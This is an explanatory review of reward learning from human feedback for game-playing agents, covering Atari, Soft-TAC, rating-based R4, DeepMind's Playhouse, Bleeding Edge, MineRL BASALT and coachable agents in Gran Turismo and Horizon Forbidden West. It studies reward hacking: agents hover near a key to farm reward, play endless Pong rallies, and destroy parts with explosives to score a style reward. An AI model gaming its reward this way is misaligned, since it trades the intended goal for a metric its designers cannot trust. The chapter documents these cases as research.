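A reward model is reliable only for the kind of play its labellers have seen. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that never appeared in the clips, and the model has to extrapolate. Reinforcement learning then pushes the agent towards whatever the model overrates.

Christiano and colleagues saw this in Pong when they collected all the labels at the start of training. Some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so they played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The labels came from the game score, so human error did not cause this. The early clips showed only poor play, and the reward model had learned only part of what the score rewards.

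To test this problem directly, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from a successful run, stopped updating it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The results were not significantly better in any game, and they were much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. As training went on, the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed.

This happens partly because labels apply to whole clips. A reward model trained on 25-step clips may learn that something good happened in a clip but not exactly when. If it gives the reward just before the agent picks up a key, the agent could collect that reward repeatedly by hovering next to the key without ever picking it up.

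The main defence is to keep labelling new clips. Labellers soon see the hovering and prefer other clips, so the reward model's score for it falls. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when they stopped updating the reward model, though they saw temporary drops in score even with regular labelling. But continued labelling did not prevent the dropped balls in Pong or the passive play in Montezuma's Revenge. In both games, the agents were following their labellers' preferences, so more labels of the same kind would only have confirmed the behaviour.

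### Soft-TAC and mislabelled pairs

Most methods for learning from comparisons still use the Bradley-Terry model and cross-entropy. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, propose a different loss. It comes from the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, or TAC, which measures how well a reward ranks clips in the same order as a person. Without ties, it is

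TAC = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

TAC ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for perfect agreement. A reward that ranks 80 out of 100 pairs the same way the person does has a TAC of 0.6.

The Sony AI researchers first used TAC to help engineers write rewards by hand. Eleven engineers adjusted the eight weights of a reward for *Lunar Lander*, a simulation in which a craft has to touch down between two flags. Six of them could see the TAC after each change. Those six reported about 30% less workload than the other five, and agents trained on their rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, against 20% for the other group. But the groups were small, and all the successful landings in the group without TAC came from one engineer's reward. Engineers who could see the TAC still changed their weights 44 times on average, so the researchers looked for a way to automate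 the process.

A computer cannot easily maximise TAC itself, because the measure stays the same until a pair changes order and then jumps. Soft-TAC smooths out the jump:

loss = 1 − average of [y · tanh(α(R₁ − R₂))]

The label y is +1 if the person chose the first clip and −1 if they chose the second. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α sets how steeply. As α grows, every pair counts as almost exactly +1 or −1, and the average approaches TAC.

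The losses differ most on pairs where the model confidently predicts the opposite of the label. The table shows how strongly one pair pushes the model to change its predictions, for α = 1. A gap of +3 means the preferred clip's predicted return is 3 points higher than the other's, and a gap of −3 means it is 3 points lower. The loss in the middle column includes Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers.

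| Gap in favour of the chosen clip | Push, plain cross-entropy | Push, cross-entropy with 10% allowance | Push, Soft-TAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| −6 | 1.00 | 0.04 | less than 0.001 |

Under plain cross-entropy, the more confidently the model's prediction contradicts a label, the more strongly that label influences training. This is useful if the label is right, but if the labeller pressed the wrong key, the error keeps pulling the model away from fitting the correct pairs. Soft-TAC saturates, meaning that its loss levels off when the contradiction is strong, so the pair has almost no further influence on training.

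In a toy example from Muslimani and colleagues, five items have the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the model has to learn a single weight to multiply them by. Four pairs correctly favour the higher value, but a fifth wrongly favours 2 over 4. With plain cross-entropy, the weight settles at about 0.5, where the four correct pairs each push it up with a force of about 0.37 and the wrong pair pushes it down with a force of 1.5. With Soft-TAC, the wrong pair soon stops mattering and the weight rises to about 2.3.

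The drawback of saturation is that the loss ignores correct labels that the model has badly misjudged, along with wrong ones. The researchers prove that wrong labels do not change the best solution, provided that each pair is more likely to have the right label than the wrong one and that some reward fits all the correct labels. But the proof applies as α becomes infinitely large, and their experiments used α = 1. They also compared Soft-TAC with plain cross-entropy, without the 10% allowance from 2017. The allowance would have made a stronger baseline because it also makes the push fade, though later, as the table shows.

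In *Lunar Lander*, one of the researchers compared 148 pairs of clips without seeing any scores. Agents trained with Soft-TAC landed on the pad 70% of the time, compared with 50% for those trained with cross-entropy. With ten training runs each, chance could easily explain the gap (p = 0.29). Agents trained with the simulation's built-in reward succeeded 100% of the time.

The built-in reward also matched the researcher's choices least closely, with a TAC of 0.62, while all 20 learned rewards scored at least 0.80. A reward can therefore agree more closely with a person's comparisons and still train an agent that lands less often. The researcher was judging more than whether the craft reached the pad. They preferred faster landings, for example, and when both craft were going to crash, the one that crashed quickly and saved fuel. Agreement on recorded clips is also weak evidence of what an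 agent will do once it starts searching for ways to raise the reward.

### Driving styles in *Gran Turismo 7*

The same researchers tried to teach driving styles in *Gran Turismo 7*, a realistic racing game. For the fast style, they took 56 drives by the game's own computer drivers and had a program rank them by lap time, which gave 1,429 pairs. The reward model learned only the weight on progress along the track, while the rest of the reward stayed constant.

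| Reward | Learned weight on progress | Average best lap (seconds) | Unfinished laps, out of 552 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in | 1.0 (set by hand) | 276.0 | 5.0 |
| Cross-entropy | about 0.5 | 277.7 | 11.0 |
| Soft-TAC | about 7 | 270.7 | 1.2 |

Soft-TAC's lead is well beyond chance, and its reward also gave the fastest laps on a second track that was in none of the pairs. Yet the two learned rewards fit the labels almost equally well, with TACs of 0.97 and 0.965. They differed in how much weight they gave progress relative to the rest of the reward, and comparisons carry little information about size. The result is not evidence about human judgement, because no person compared the laps and the fast driver learned indirectly from lap times.

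For the aggressive and timid styles, experts judged videos of 79 races from Capobianco and colleagues' coachable agent, which can drive in different styles on request. They saw no accompanying data and ranked the drives in small groups from most aggressive to most timid, using signs such as collisions, leaving the track and attempts to overtake. Their rankings gave 118 pairs, from which the reward model learned one weight for overtaking and one for collisions.

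The researchers then measured the new agents in three-lap races against 19 opponents:

| Style wanted | Reward | Collisions | Times off the track | Overtaking attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Built-in | 9.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Aggressive | Cross-entropy | 19.0 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Aggressive | Soft-TAC | 24.1 | 7.9 | 4.0 |
| Timid | Built-in | 4.4 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Timid | Cross-entropy | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
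| Timid | Soft-TAC | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

The two Soft-TAC drivers clearly differ from each other, and the timid one had fewer collisions than the driver trained on the built-in reward. Its advantage over cross-entropy is less certain. The aggressive driver hit other cars more than twice as often as the driver trained on the built-in reward, but it didn't try to overtake more often or finish higher. Its learned reward had almost no penalty for collisions. Someone who asks for an aggressive opponent may want bold overtaking rather than more collisions.

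The driving styles came from selection as well as training. The researchers saved many versions of each agent and picked those whose driving best fitted the style they wanted. Agents trained on the built-in reward had 9.3 collisions when selected for aggression and 4.4 when selected for caution, even though that reward is the same in both halves of the table. Selection probably accounts for much of that difference.

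The timid reward was also a poor model of the experts' opinions. Its TAC was about −0.27, so it put nearly two thirds of their pairs in the wrong order. This is probably because the researchers did not allow negative weights, so the reward could stop encouraging the agent to overtake but could not discourage overtaking. A heavy penalty for collisions was still enough to make the agent drive timidly.

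The experiment used human judgement only as training data. The researchers graded the trained drivers on collisions, overtaking and finishing place. They did not report whether the experts would have called the new drivers aggressive or timid, or whether players would enjoy racing against them.

### Ratings instead of pairs

A labeller comparing two clips cannot say that both are bad. They can only pick the better one or call it a tie, which looks the same as a tie between two excellent clips. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026), people instead rate one clip at a time, on a scale such as bad, neutral and good. Unlike the live marks in TAMER and COACH, these ratings apply to recorded clips, and they train a reward model.

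Their method, R4, uses only the order of the ratings. The computer takes one clip from each level of the scale and ranks the clips by their predicted returns. The loss is the average squared difference between these ranks and the ratings. Suppose three clips are rated 1, 2 and 0, and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. It has placed the best clip correctly but swapped the other two, so the loss is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. Ranks change in jumps, as TAC does, so the computer uses a smoothed version of them.

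Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with three methods that learn from pairs, on six tasks in which simulated bodies learn to stand, walk or run. Every method received the same number of labels. R4 learned faster than all the others in three tasks and finished with a higher return in four. It would also have given a labeller less to watch, since each comparison involves two clips instead of one. But a program computed all the labels from the task's own reward. The test therefore left out the most likely sources of error in ratings, which are people getting tired or changing their minds about what counts as good.

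Eight people took part in a separate test with two simulated robots, an arm that reaches for a target and a one-legged hopper. Each person chose how many rating levels to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. They often gave different ratings to clips with about the same task reward. R4 still learned well from their ratings, and it beat an earlier rating method designed to give all clips on the same level similar returns.

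Ratings can also be converted into pairs, because any two clips with different ratings form one. Muslimani and colleagues turned one participant's 159 ratings of the robot arm into 9,195 pairs. These pairs are not independent, so one careless rating can spoil more than a hundred of them. Labellers can also give more detail while still comparing clips. Kharyal and colleagues cite 2021 work by Wilde and colleagues in which people said how strongly they preferred one clip, and these answers trained better rewards than plain choices did.

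After the session, the eight participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task feels. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average workload was 2.05, with mental demand and effort both at 2.29. They did not find rating clips hard, but none of them compared pairs, so the study cannot show which is easier. Kharyal and colleagues cite a 2024 study by White and colleagues in which people found ratings less effortful than comparisons and felt more successful at the task.

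Christiano and colleagues, however, had chosen pairs because people gave much more consistent answers when comparing clips than when scoring them. Both findings can be true, since rating a single clip may take less thought than comparing two but leave more room for standards to drift. Kharyal and colleagues expect some drift, and R4 lets labellers add or merge rating levels as they go. But their human participants rated a fixed set of clips, so the study did not test how well people keep to a scale while the agent is still learning.

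## Correcting agents that first learned by imitating people

Christiano and colleagues first showed their Atari labellers clips of an agent pressing buttons at random. In a large 3D game, such clips would give labellers almost nothing to judge. In *Bleeding Edge*, an online game for two teams of four, each player starts on a small island, and a good player needs about 10 seconds to reach one of the pads that launch players towards the main battle. An agent acting at random never reaches one. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) instead trained an agent to copy recorded human play, and it reached a pad 56% of the time.

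Imitation learning trains a network to predict what a player did next from what was on their screen. Labellers recognise the resulting agent's behaviour and can tell which attempts went well. But the agent copies whatever is in the recordings, including the habits of beginners and of players who want to spoil the match. Feedback then has less to teach than it did in Atari, where the agent started from nothing. It makes some human ways of playing more common and others rarer.

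Feedback can also correct a known weakness of imitation. A small mistake may take the agent somewhere no human player went, where it has nothing to copy, so it makes more mistakes. Labellers who judge the agent's own play see what it does in those places.

### Five million marks in the Playhouse

The Playhouse is a simulated house full of furniture and movable objects, built at the AI company DeepMind. Two players share it. The setter gives instructions or asks questions, and the solver carries them out or answers. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained an agent to be the solver in five steps:

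1. The agent learned by copying recordings of two people playing together.
2. People gave this agent instructions in five-minute episodes. In some episodes a second person watched, took over the controls when the agent failed, and then handed them back.
3. Labellers watched recordings of all these kinds of play and marked moments when the solver got closer to doing what the setter had asked, or further from it.
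4. The computer fitted a reward model to the marks.
5. Reinforcement learning trained the agent to earn more of the predicted reward, while the agent also went on copying human play.

The labellers made 5,104,000 marks over 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode. Their instructions gave the example of a request to put an orange duck on a shelf in the bedroom. Picking up the duck or carrying it into the bedroom counted as progress. Picking up something else, knocking objects over or saying irrelevant words counted as a mistake. Labellers therefore judged progress on the task and had no separate way to reward a solver for being graceful or pleasant to play with.

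### Comparing earlier and later moments

Labellers can compare two Atari clips because both show the same game. Two Playhouse episodes may have different rooms, requests and conversations, and Abramson and colleagues found them too dissimilar to compare. So they used each mark to compare two moments in the same episode. If a labeller approves when the solver picks up the duck, the situation just after that moment counts as better than the one just before.

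The reward model estimates a utility, U, for everything that has happened in the episode so far. During training, the computer takes two moments from an episode and looks at the marks between them:

- If all the marks are positive, the later moment should have the higher utility.
- If all the marks are negative, the earlier moment should have the higher utility.
- If there are no marks, the two utilities should be about the same.
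- If there are marks of both kinds, the computer skips the pair.

The two utilities go into the Bradley-Terry formula, so the researchers call this an inter-temporal Bradley-Terry model. The agent's reward for each step is the change in utility:

r = U(after the step) − U(before the step)

The table gives an invented example for the duck.

| What the solver does | Utility afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|
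| Hears the instruction | 0 | |
| Picks up the duck | 1 | +1 |
| Carries it into the bedroom | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| Drops it on the floor | 0.5 | −1 |
| Picks it up again | 1.5 | +1 |
| Puts it on the shelf | 3 | +1.5 |

The rewards add up to 3, the final utility minus the starting utility. Dropping the duck and picking it up again gains the solver nothing, as long as the model's penalty for the drop equals its reward for the pick-up. This closes the loophole that let an agent earn endless positive feedback by pacing a corridor. The researchers also discounted later rewards, with γ = 0.96.

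Abramson and colleagues also tried treating the marks as points. Their second reward model predicted at each step whether a labeller would give a positive mark, a negative mark or none, and the agent received +1, −1 or 0 accordingly. Agents trained this way did better than agents trained only by imitation, but significantly worse than agents trained on changes in utility. This is some evidence for treating marks as comparisons rather than points, although the two reward models also differed in how they produced their output.

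Both models started from the imitation agent's network, which already recognised objects and words, and learned from artificial mistakes as well as the marks. The computer created these mistakes in a third of the episodes by swapping in an instruction or answer from another episode. For example, a solver might fetch a duck after a request for a tower.

### Practising against recorded instructions

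To give the agent enough practice without live setters, the researchers rebuilt the room from an old episode and replayed the setter's words and movements. The agent could act differently from the original solver, and the reward model scored its actions.

A recorded setter can't react to the solver, so it won't answer even the relevant questions that labellers were told to approve of, such as whether the setter meant the white ball or the red one. The researchers also tried replacing the recordings with a second agent that had learned to imitate setters. Solvers trained with this agent did as well as those trained with recordings in live tests and on easy recorded scenarios, but worse on hard ones.

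### Tests with people

In the live test, people spent five minutes as setters, giving the agent 3.5 instructions on average and saying whether it had succeeded. The agent trained on feedback succeeded 89% of the time, significantly more often than the agent trained by imitation alone, and it finished sooner. Abramson and colleagues report its success rate as 93% of the human rate in one place and 92% in another, so human solvers must have succeeded about 96% of the time.

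The true gap between the two agents may be wider than the live test measured. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), by the same DeepMind team, reports that people tend to give somewhat easier instructions to weaker agents. To avoid this problem, the team designed a second kind of test, in which the computer replays the start of a recorded episode, hands control to the agent after the instruction, and records what happens next. People then watch the recording and judge whether the agent succeeded. Every agent gets the same instructions, and judging takes people less than a sixth of the time that live tests do.

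For the feedback study, the researchers drew 162 scenarios from episodes in which setters had been trying to make the agent fail. One setter asked for a tower of white objects in the living room, and another asked whether the bed was larger than the sofa. Each agent tried every scenario ten times. The agent trained on feedback again did significantly better than the imitation agent, and it beat an imitation agent with more than twice as many adjustable parameters. Training on feedback helped more with carrying out instructions than with answering questions.

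The team also repeated the cycle for one task, building towers. People gave the imitation agent tower-building instructions in 55,000 episodes, which labellers then marked. The improved agent played another 66,000 episodes, and labellers marked those too. Each round produced a better agent, and the second agent outscored people on a set of tower scenarios, though "people" here probably means the average participant, who was not an expert. On an earlier set of general scenarios, people passed about 73% of the time, partly because some struggled with the controls and some judges were strict. Practised players came close to 100%.

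### Against agents trained on scripted rewards

The researchers also trained some agents on a conventional reward, again combining reinforcement learning with imitation. The reward came from six types of task for which code generated the instructions and checked whether the agent had succeeded: going somewhere, lifting something, putting one object next to another, naming a colour, counting objects and saying whether an object was in the room. The agents trained on human marks took the same tests but never received a reward from these checks.

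The agents rewarded for passing the programmers' scripted checks did well on the scripted tasks but poorly in the 162 scenarios, which used requests that people had made up. The agents trained on human marks also improved on the scripted tasks. When asked to place one object next to another, they succeeded about twice as often as agents trained by imitation alone.

This is one of the clearest comparisons between a coded reward and human feedback in a game-like world, but the two groups of agents also practised different tasks. One group practised six types of task with machine-written instructions, while the other practised whatever setters had asked for over thousands of episodes. The narrow range of tasks could explain the first group's poor scores even if the coded checks were flawless, and Abramson and colleagues suggest that these agents could not generalise to the variety of human requests.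 The study did not train an agent on human marks for the same six tasks, which would have separated the two explanations.

In practice the two are hard to separate, because code cannot easily score arbitrary requests. To check whether an agent has lifted something, a programmer has to decide how high it must go, and the answer may depend on the object. The agent's answer to a question like "what are you looking at right now" is even harder to score with code. A labeller can judge all of these with the same two buttons. The result supports using human marks where people can ask for anything, but it gives little reason to replace a coded reward in a game where one number captures the goal.

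The people in these tests judged whether the agent succeeded, so the results measure how effective it seemed to them. Abramson and colleagues say they aimed for natural interaction, but they did not report whether setters found the agent natural or enjoyed interacting with it. The marks could also make an agent short-sighted. If another toy is blocking the shelf, the solver has to pick it up first, but the labelling instructions list picking up anything other than the duck as a mistake. An agent that has learned to avoid such moves may never clear the shelf.

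### Choosing one route in *Bleeding Edge*

Jelley and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested in isolation the idea that feedback selects among human ways of playing. Players in *Bleeding Edge* can leave the starting island by a left, middle or right launch pad, and the best one depends on where their opponents are. The researchers wanted an agent that always took the same pad.

Their method follows the usual steps for training chatbots. The agent first imitated 9,875 hours of play from 8,788 matches, seeing only the screen and producing controller inputs. At this stage it reached a pad 56% of the time, with a bias towards the middle one. After it also imitated 300 selected runs, 100 for each pad and all with the same character, it reached a pad 89% of the time and used all three about equally. An agent trained only on the 300 runs failed about twice as often and was worse at getting back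 on course after a wrong turn.

The researchers next recorded 1,000 of the agent's runs and used a program to compare them. The program ranked runs that reached the chosen pad highest, then runs that reached another pad, then runs that reached none. Within each group, it ranked shorter runs higher. A reward model built on the agent's own network needed only about 100 of these comparisons to correctly predict more than 90% of the comparisons between new runs. Models that did not use the agent's network were less accurate, so what the agent had learned by imitation also helped the reward model predict how runs would be ranked.

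The reward model gave each new run a single rating between 0 and 1, and training strengthened all the actions in the run in proportion to that rating. After 9,600 runs, or about a day of play, the agent consistently went left. When the researchers chose the right-hand pad instead, the agent reached it only about 40% of the time.

This happened because of the runs the agent was already producing. Players start from one of four points, two of them on the right, but only 1% of the agent's successful runs to the right-hand pad began at those two. In half of its games, the agent almost never did what the researchers wanted, so the reward had almost no successful runs to reinforce. Training on the 300 selected runs had made the agent more reliable but less varied. An agent trained without them learned to reach the left and right pads more evenly, but ended up less reliable.

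Jelley and colleagues solved the problem by adding an extra round of imitation before reinforcement learning, in which the agent copied the 20% of its recorded runs that the reward model scored highest. The agent then went right often enough to be rewarded for it, and it learned to take the right-hand pad within the same day of training.

The experiment shows that feedback can select one human habit, but can fail when that habit is rare. It provides little evidence about human judgement, because a program that can tell which pad an agent reached could have supplied the reward directly, and a real designer's choices would contain errors. The researchers measured where the agents went, but nobody rated how they moved or what they were like to play with.

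### The MineRL BASALT contests

The MineRL BASALT contests, held in *Minecraft* in 2021 and 2022, came closer to asking people what they thought of the finished agents. They set four tasks that have no score: find a cave, make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, build a pen for animals, and build a house that suits its village. The organisers supplied recordings of people doing each task, and entrants could use any method. Judges watched videos of two agents and chose the one that had done the task better. A rating system like the one used in chess turned their choices into scores.

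The contests were meant to encourage learning from human feedback, but the 2021 results provide almost no evidence about marks or comparisons. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that none of the top teams collected feedback on their agents during training. The winning team, KAIROS, combined hand-written routines with a network that had learned to navigate by imitation, while the runner-up used imitation alone. The organisers' own imitation agent, which any team could build on, finished below all three prize winners.

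The third-placed team built a reward model from comparisons between clips, but ran out of time to ask people and used a program to choose between them instead. The program ranked human clips above the agent's, the agent's above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these choices more than 80% of the time, but training on it brought no visible improvement, and the team submitted its imitation agent instead. The reward model may have learned to tell a person from a bot without learning much about what makes a good waterfall.

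The 2022 contest is a better test, because two of the entries that the organisers describe used human comparisons. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) gives the following average scores, where zero is the average. They are based on 3,049 comparisons by 65 paid online workers who had passed a quiz about *Minecraft*.

| Entry | Main method | Score |
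|---|---|---|
| Two expert players | | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp (first) | Hand-written routines, image recognition and some imitation | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second) | Copying human actions from the most similar recorded moment | 0.13 |
| voggite (third) | Imitation with some hand-written rules | 0.06 |
| Organisers' baseline | Imitation | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | Imitation plus a reward learned from comparisons | −0.36 |
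| KABasalt | Imitation, then a reward learned from comparisons | −0.38 |
| Random agent | | −1.35 |

Neither entry that learned from comparisons beat the imitation baseline, but the gap was tiny, and KAIROS did slightly better than the baseline at finding caves and building houses. Both entries finished far behind the winner, which used hand-written routines, as KAIROS had when it won the year before.

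Feedback also had little chance to work in the contest. Under its rules, the organisers retrained the leading entries with at most 10 hours of human input and four days of computing, shared among four tasks. At the pace of the Atari labellers, 10 hours would yield about 7,500 comparisons, while the Playhouse had 5.1 million marks. KABasalt's team also spent much of its effort getting existing software to work together. The contests show that scripting and careful imitation were the better use of a small budget in 2022, but not what more feedback would have done.

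The judges also answered more detailed questions. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that GoUp's agent made waterfalls nearly as reliably as people did, but did badly at choosing a good spot and taking a good picture. A check for flowing water would have missed both problems. No agent beat the human players on any question, including which player seemed more human-like. In 2021, judges had compared the agents separately for human-likeness, and KAIROS won that prize with a partly scripted agent. Hand-written routines therefore don't always look robotic, even though players in the *Electronic Arts* study rated rule-based bots lowest for human-likeness.

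### Developments since 2024

Retraining an agent on a small amount of feedback can damage what it learned by imitation. Zhao, Lian and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Goal Tuning*, avoid this by leaving the network alone. Their *Minecraft* agents take a goal as input, in the form of a list of numbers, and the computer adjusts only those numbers. It first records around 100 runs and sorts out good and bad ones. It then looks for a goal that makes the good runs more likely and the bad ones less likely, without a separate reward model:

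loss = −ln[1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))]

Δ = ln(new / old probability of the good run) − ln(new / old probability of the bad run)

The number β sets how strongly the preferences count. With β = 1, the loss starts at 0.69. If a new goal makes the good run twice as likely and the bad run half as likely, Δ is 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.22.

Tuning the goal using both good and bad runs improved two imitation-trained agents by an average of 72.0% and 81.6% across 17 tasks. On one task, tuning the goal to imitate good runs alone cut the agent's result from 42.0 to 18.2, while using both kinds raised it to 57.2. When the researchers changed the surroundings, adjusting the goal also worked 13.4% better than retraining the whole network. People can sort the runs into good and bad, but for tasks with a game reward, such as collecting wood, the researchers used the reward to sort them, so most of the gains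 are in task success as measured by code.

Robotics researchers have applied a similar idea to moments when a person takes over from a robot, as the second player sometimes did in the Playhouse. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), the computer stores the person's correction as the preferred action and the robot's own plan as the rejected one. Training makes the correction more likely than the plan, while the robot keeps imitating its original demonstrations. Each takeover provides both an example to copy and a comparison, without anyone having to label a recording afterwards.

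Google DeepMind has gone further by using a language model as the judge. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent built on the company's Gemini model and trained mostly on recordings of people playing, both in the Playhouse and in commercial games such as *No Man's Sky* and *Valheim*. The agent can then keep learning in a new game, where Gemini models set its tasks and score its attempts. This avoids the cost of collecting millions of human marks, but the reward now depends on a language model's scores, which may differ from a player's judgment of success.

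## Agents that players can instruct during a game

A style request reaches the trained network as an extra input, much like the position of an enemy. Unlike marks and comparisons, it does not change the agent's policy. A player can therefore ask for a different style a second later, but cannot teach the agent a style that its developers left out.

A style request such as "use your spear" only affects how the agent fights, whereas the setters' instructions in the Playhouse specified tasks, such as "Put the orange duck on the shelf."

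### Style weights as an input

In their work at Sony, published in July 2026, Capobianco and colleagues split the reward into a fixed part for the task and an adjustable part for style:

r = task reward + θ₁ · style reward 1 + θ₂ · style reward 2 + …

Each style reward is a piece of code that rewards one behaviour, such as hitting enemies with a spear, and its weight θ sets how much that behaviour counts. A weight of 0 means no preference, and a negative weight reverses the incentive. In *Gran Turismo*, for example, one style reward penalises tyre wear. A negative weight instead rewards the agent for wearing out its tyres, and the agent learns to drift through corners.

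Suppose an agent can fight an enemy with a bow or a spear. The bow earns a task return of 10. The spear is riskier and earns a task return of 7, plus 2 points from the style reward for close combat.

| Weight on close combat | Return with bow | Return with spear |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 |
| 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 |
| 3 | 10 | 13 |

The spear becomes the better choice once the weight passes 1.5. The policy network receives the weight as an input, so it can learn to use the bow below that point and the spear above it. Without that input, the same spear attack would earn different rewards for reasons the network couldn't detect, and the agent would have to learn one compromise for all weights. The critic, which estimates future reward, also receives the weights. Real fights involve many choices with different break-even points, so raising a weight tends to shift behaviour gradually.

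Each training battle uses one randomly chosen set of weights, but the computer can also learn about other weights from the same battle, because changing the weights afterward changes only the rewards for the recorded actions. For every stored step, it keeps the original weights, draws four more sets at random and recalculates the reward under each. A spear attack from a battle with no style request can therefore also help train the agent for close combat. Capobianco and colleagues call this method task impersonation. Without it, the agent won less often against the two hardest enemies and followed requests less closely.

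The choice of weights during training also affected performance. In 87% of battles, only one style had a nonzero weight, and its strength varied. Performance dropped when the researchers varied all the weights independently, probably because many of the requests contradicted one another. Using a single fixed strength for each style also worked less well than varying it.

The method builds on work by de Woillemont and colleagues, who used adjustable rewards in 2021 and 2022 to produce different playing styles in a small turn-based game. Rewards learned from comparisons of clips could replace Sony's hand-written ones in the formula.

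### Twenty fighting styles in *Horizon Forbidden West*

The largest test took place in *Horizon Forbidden West*, an adventure game in which the heroine, Aloy, fights animal-like machines. The agent controlled Aloy, so a player who gave it requests would be directing their own character rather than a teammate. It read data from the game engine instead of the screen, chose an action five times a second, and could press only button combinations that a casual player might manage.

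Eighteen style rewards covered close combat, traps, six weapons, seven elemental effects such as fire and shock, and the removal of three kinds of machine part. The researchers also tested the agent with no request, and with a request to avoid the Skykiller, an explosive weapon it otherwise favoured. Five separately trained agents each fought ten battles for every combination of the resulting 20 styles, 19 enemies and three locations, or 57,000 battles in all.

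For most styles, the researchers measured obedience with a style score, the share of Aloy's damage that came from the requested source. The requested source generally dominated, and the agent largely stopped using the Skykiller when asked to avoid it. Some requests were harder to satisfy. Shock scored only 0.41, partly because the agent first has to build up the shock effect, and only damage done while the effect lasts counts.

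In training, the request stayed the same throughout a battle, but the researchers found that the agent could still change weapons mid-battle. Averaged across all weapon pairs and enemies, the switch took 3.5 steps (0.7 seconds), and the win rate and style score both stayed close to 1.

The agent also handled some requests and opponents that were rare or absent in its training. When the researchers asked for a weapon and an elemental effect together, the requested weapon did the most damage of any weapon in 15 of 16 combinations, and the requested element did the most of any element in 12. The agent won between 88% and 95% of its battles against three unfamiliar machines, including one that could fly, which none of the training enemies could do.

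Pairs of strong enemies were much harder to beat. The agent won 75% of fights against one Thunderjaw but only 23% against two. It still followed requests almost as closely, with its style score falling only from 0.77 to 0.69. A human teammate might well drop a request that was getting them killed, but with this agent the player would have to notice the danger and lower the request's weight.

### What it costs to follow a request

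Asking an agent to play in a certain style can make it worse at its task. As the researchers raised the weight on close combat, the win rate fell from nearly 1.0 to 0.4. In their main test, the win rate averaged 0.83 with the weight at about 95% of its maximum, so the 0.4 figure may come from the very top of the range or from a different mix of battles. A player who wants more wins can choose a lower weight and accept some use of other weapons.

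Performance could have dropped partly because one network had to learn so many styles. To check, Capobianco and colleagues trained specialist agents on one style each.

| Style | Style score, coachable agent | Style score, specialist | Win rate, coachable agent | Win rate, specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close combat | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Traps | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Icestorm Boltblaster (a weapon) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
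| Shock | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Removing canisters | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.65 |

The specialists did only slightly better than the coachable agent at the first three styles, which suggests that most of the lost battles came from the restriction itself, since fighting a huge machine with a spear is hard. For canisters, the coachable agent was better on both measures. Capobianco and colleagues suggest that practising other styles taught it useful skills or led it to explore more. The shock specialist obeyed more closely but lost far more often, so neither agent was clearly better at that style.

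In *Gran Turismo*, asking the agent to save fuel or tyres delayed its pit stop by as much as 60%, but the strongest requests slowed it by 2 to 3 seconds per lap. Suppose a set of tyres lasts 10 laps at full pace and 16 with the strongest request. In a 16-lap race, an agent following that request avoids a stop but loses 32 to 48 seconds on the track. The request saves time overall only if a stop would take longer than that, and a player who knows the race may judge this better than the agent.

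A separate driver let users set how much room it left other cars. With smaller sideways margins, it overtook more when starting behind and blocked more when starting in front, so it won more often from both positions, but it also had more collisions.

### Removing parts with explosives

Machines in *Horizon Forbidden West* carry weapons, shields and canisters that Aloy can knock off. When asked to remove these parts, the agent removed about twice as many as under other styles. But the style reward was the same whether a part came off or was destroyed, so the agent used the Skykiller's explosives, which often took out several parts at once. Capobianco and colleagues call this strategy crude. When asked to remove one kind of part, the agent tended to remove the other kinds too.

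Agents trained on game scores or learned rewards also find the easiest way to earn points. The number of parts removed would suggest success, but a player who wanted an intact canister would be left with wreckage. Once engineers had seen the problem, they could fix this case by rewarding the agent only for detached parts. They would still have to check all 18 style rewards for similar loopholes, and combinations of requests may create others.

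The style scores don't measure whether players would feel that the agent had understood them, and the study reports no ratings from players. Nobody gave the agent live requests in these experiments. The researchers chose the settings that stood in for requests, and in a battle where the agent switched between several styles, a script made the changes. For a request like "use your spear", the share of damage done with the spear is probably close to what a player would notice, but "drive aggressively" is much more open to interpretation.

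### Opponents chosen from players' comments

A player's comments can also decide which agent they face. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (*Enhancing Player Enjoyment with a Two-Tier DRL and LLM-Based Agent System*, 2025) trained a collection of opponents for *Street Fighter II*, a one-on-one fighting game, and let a language model choose among them based on those comments. The comments do not retrain the opponents, and the player cannot redirect one during a match.

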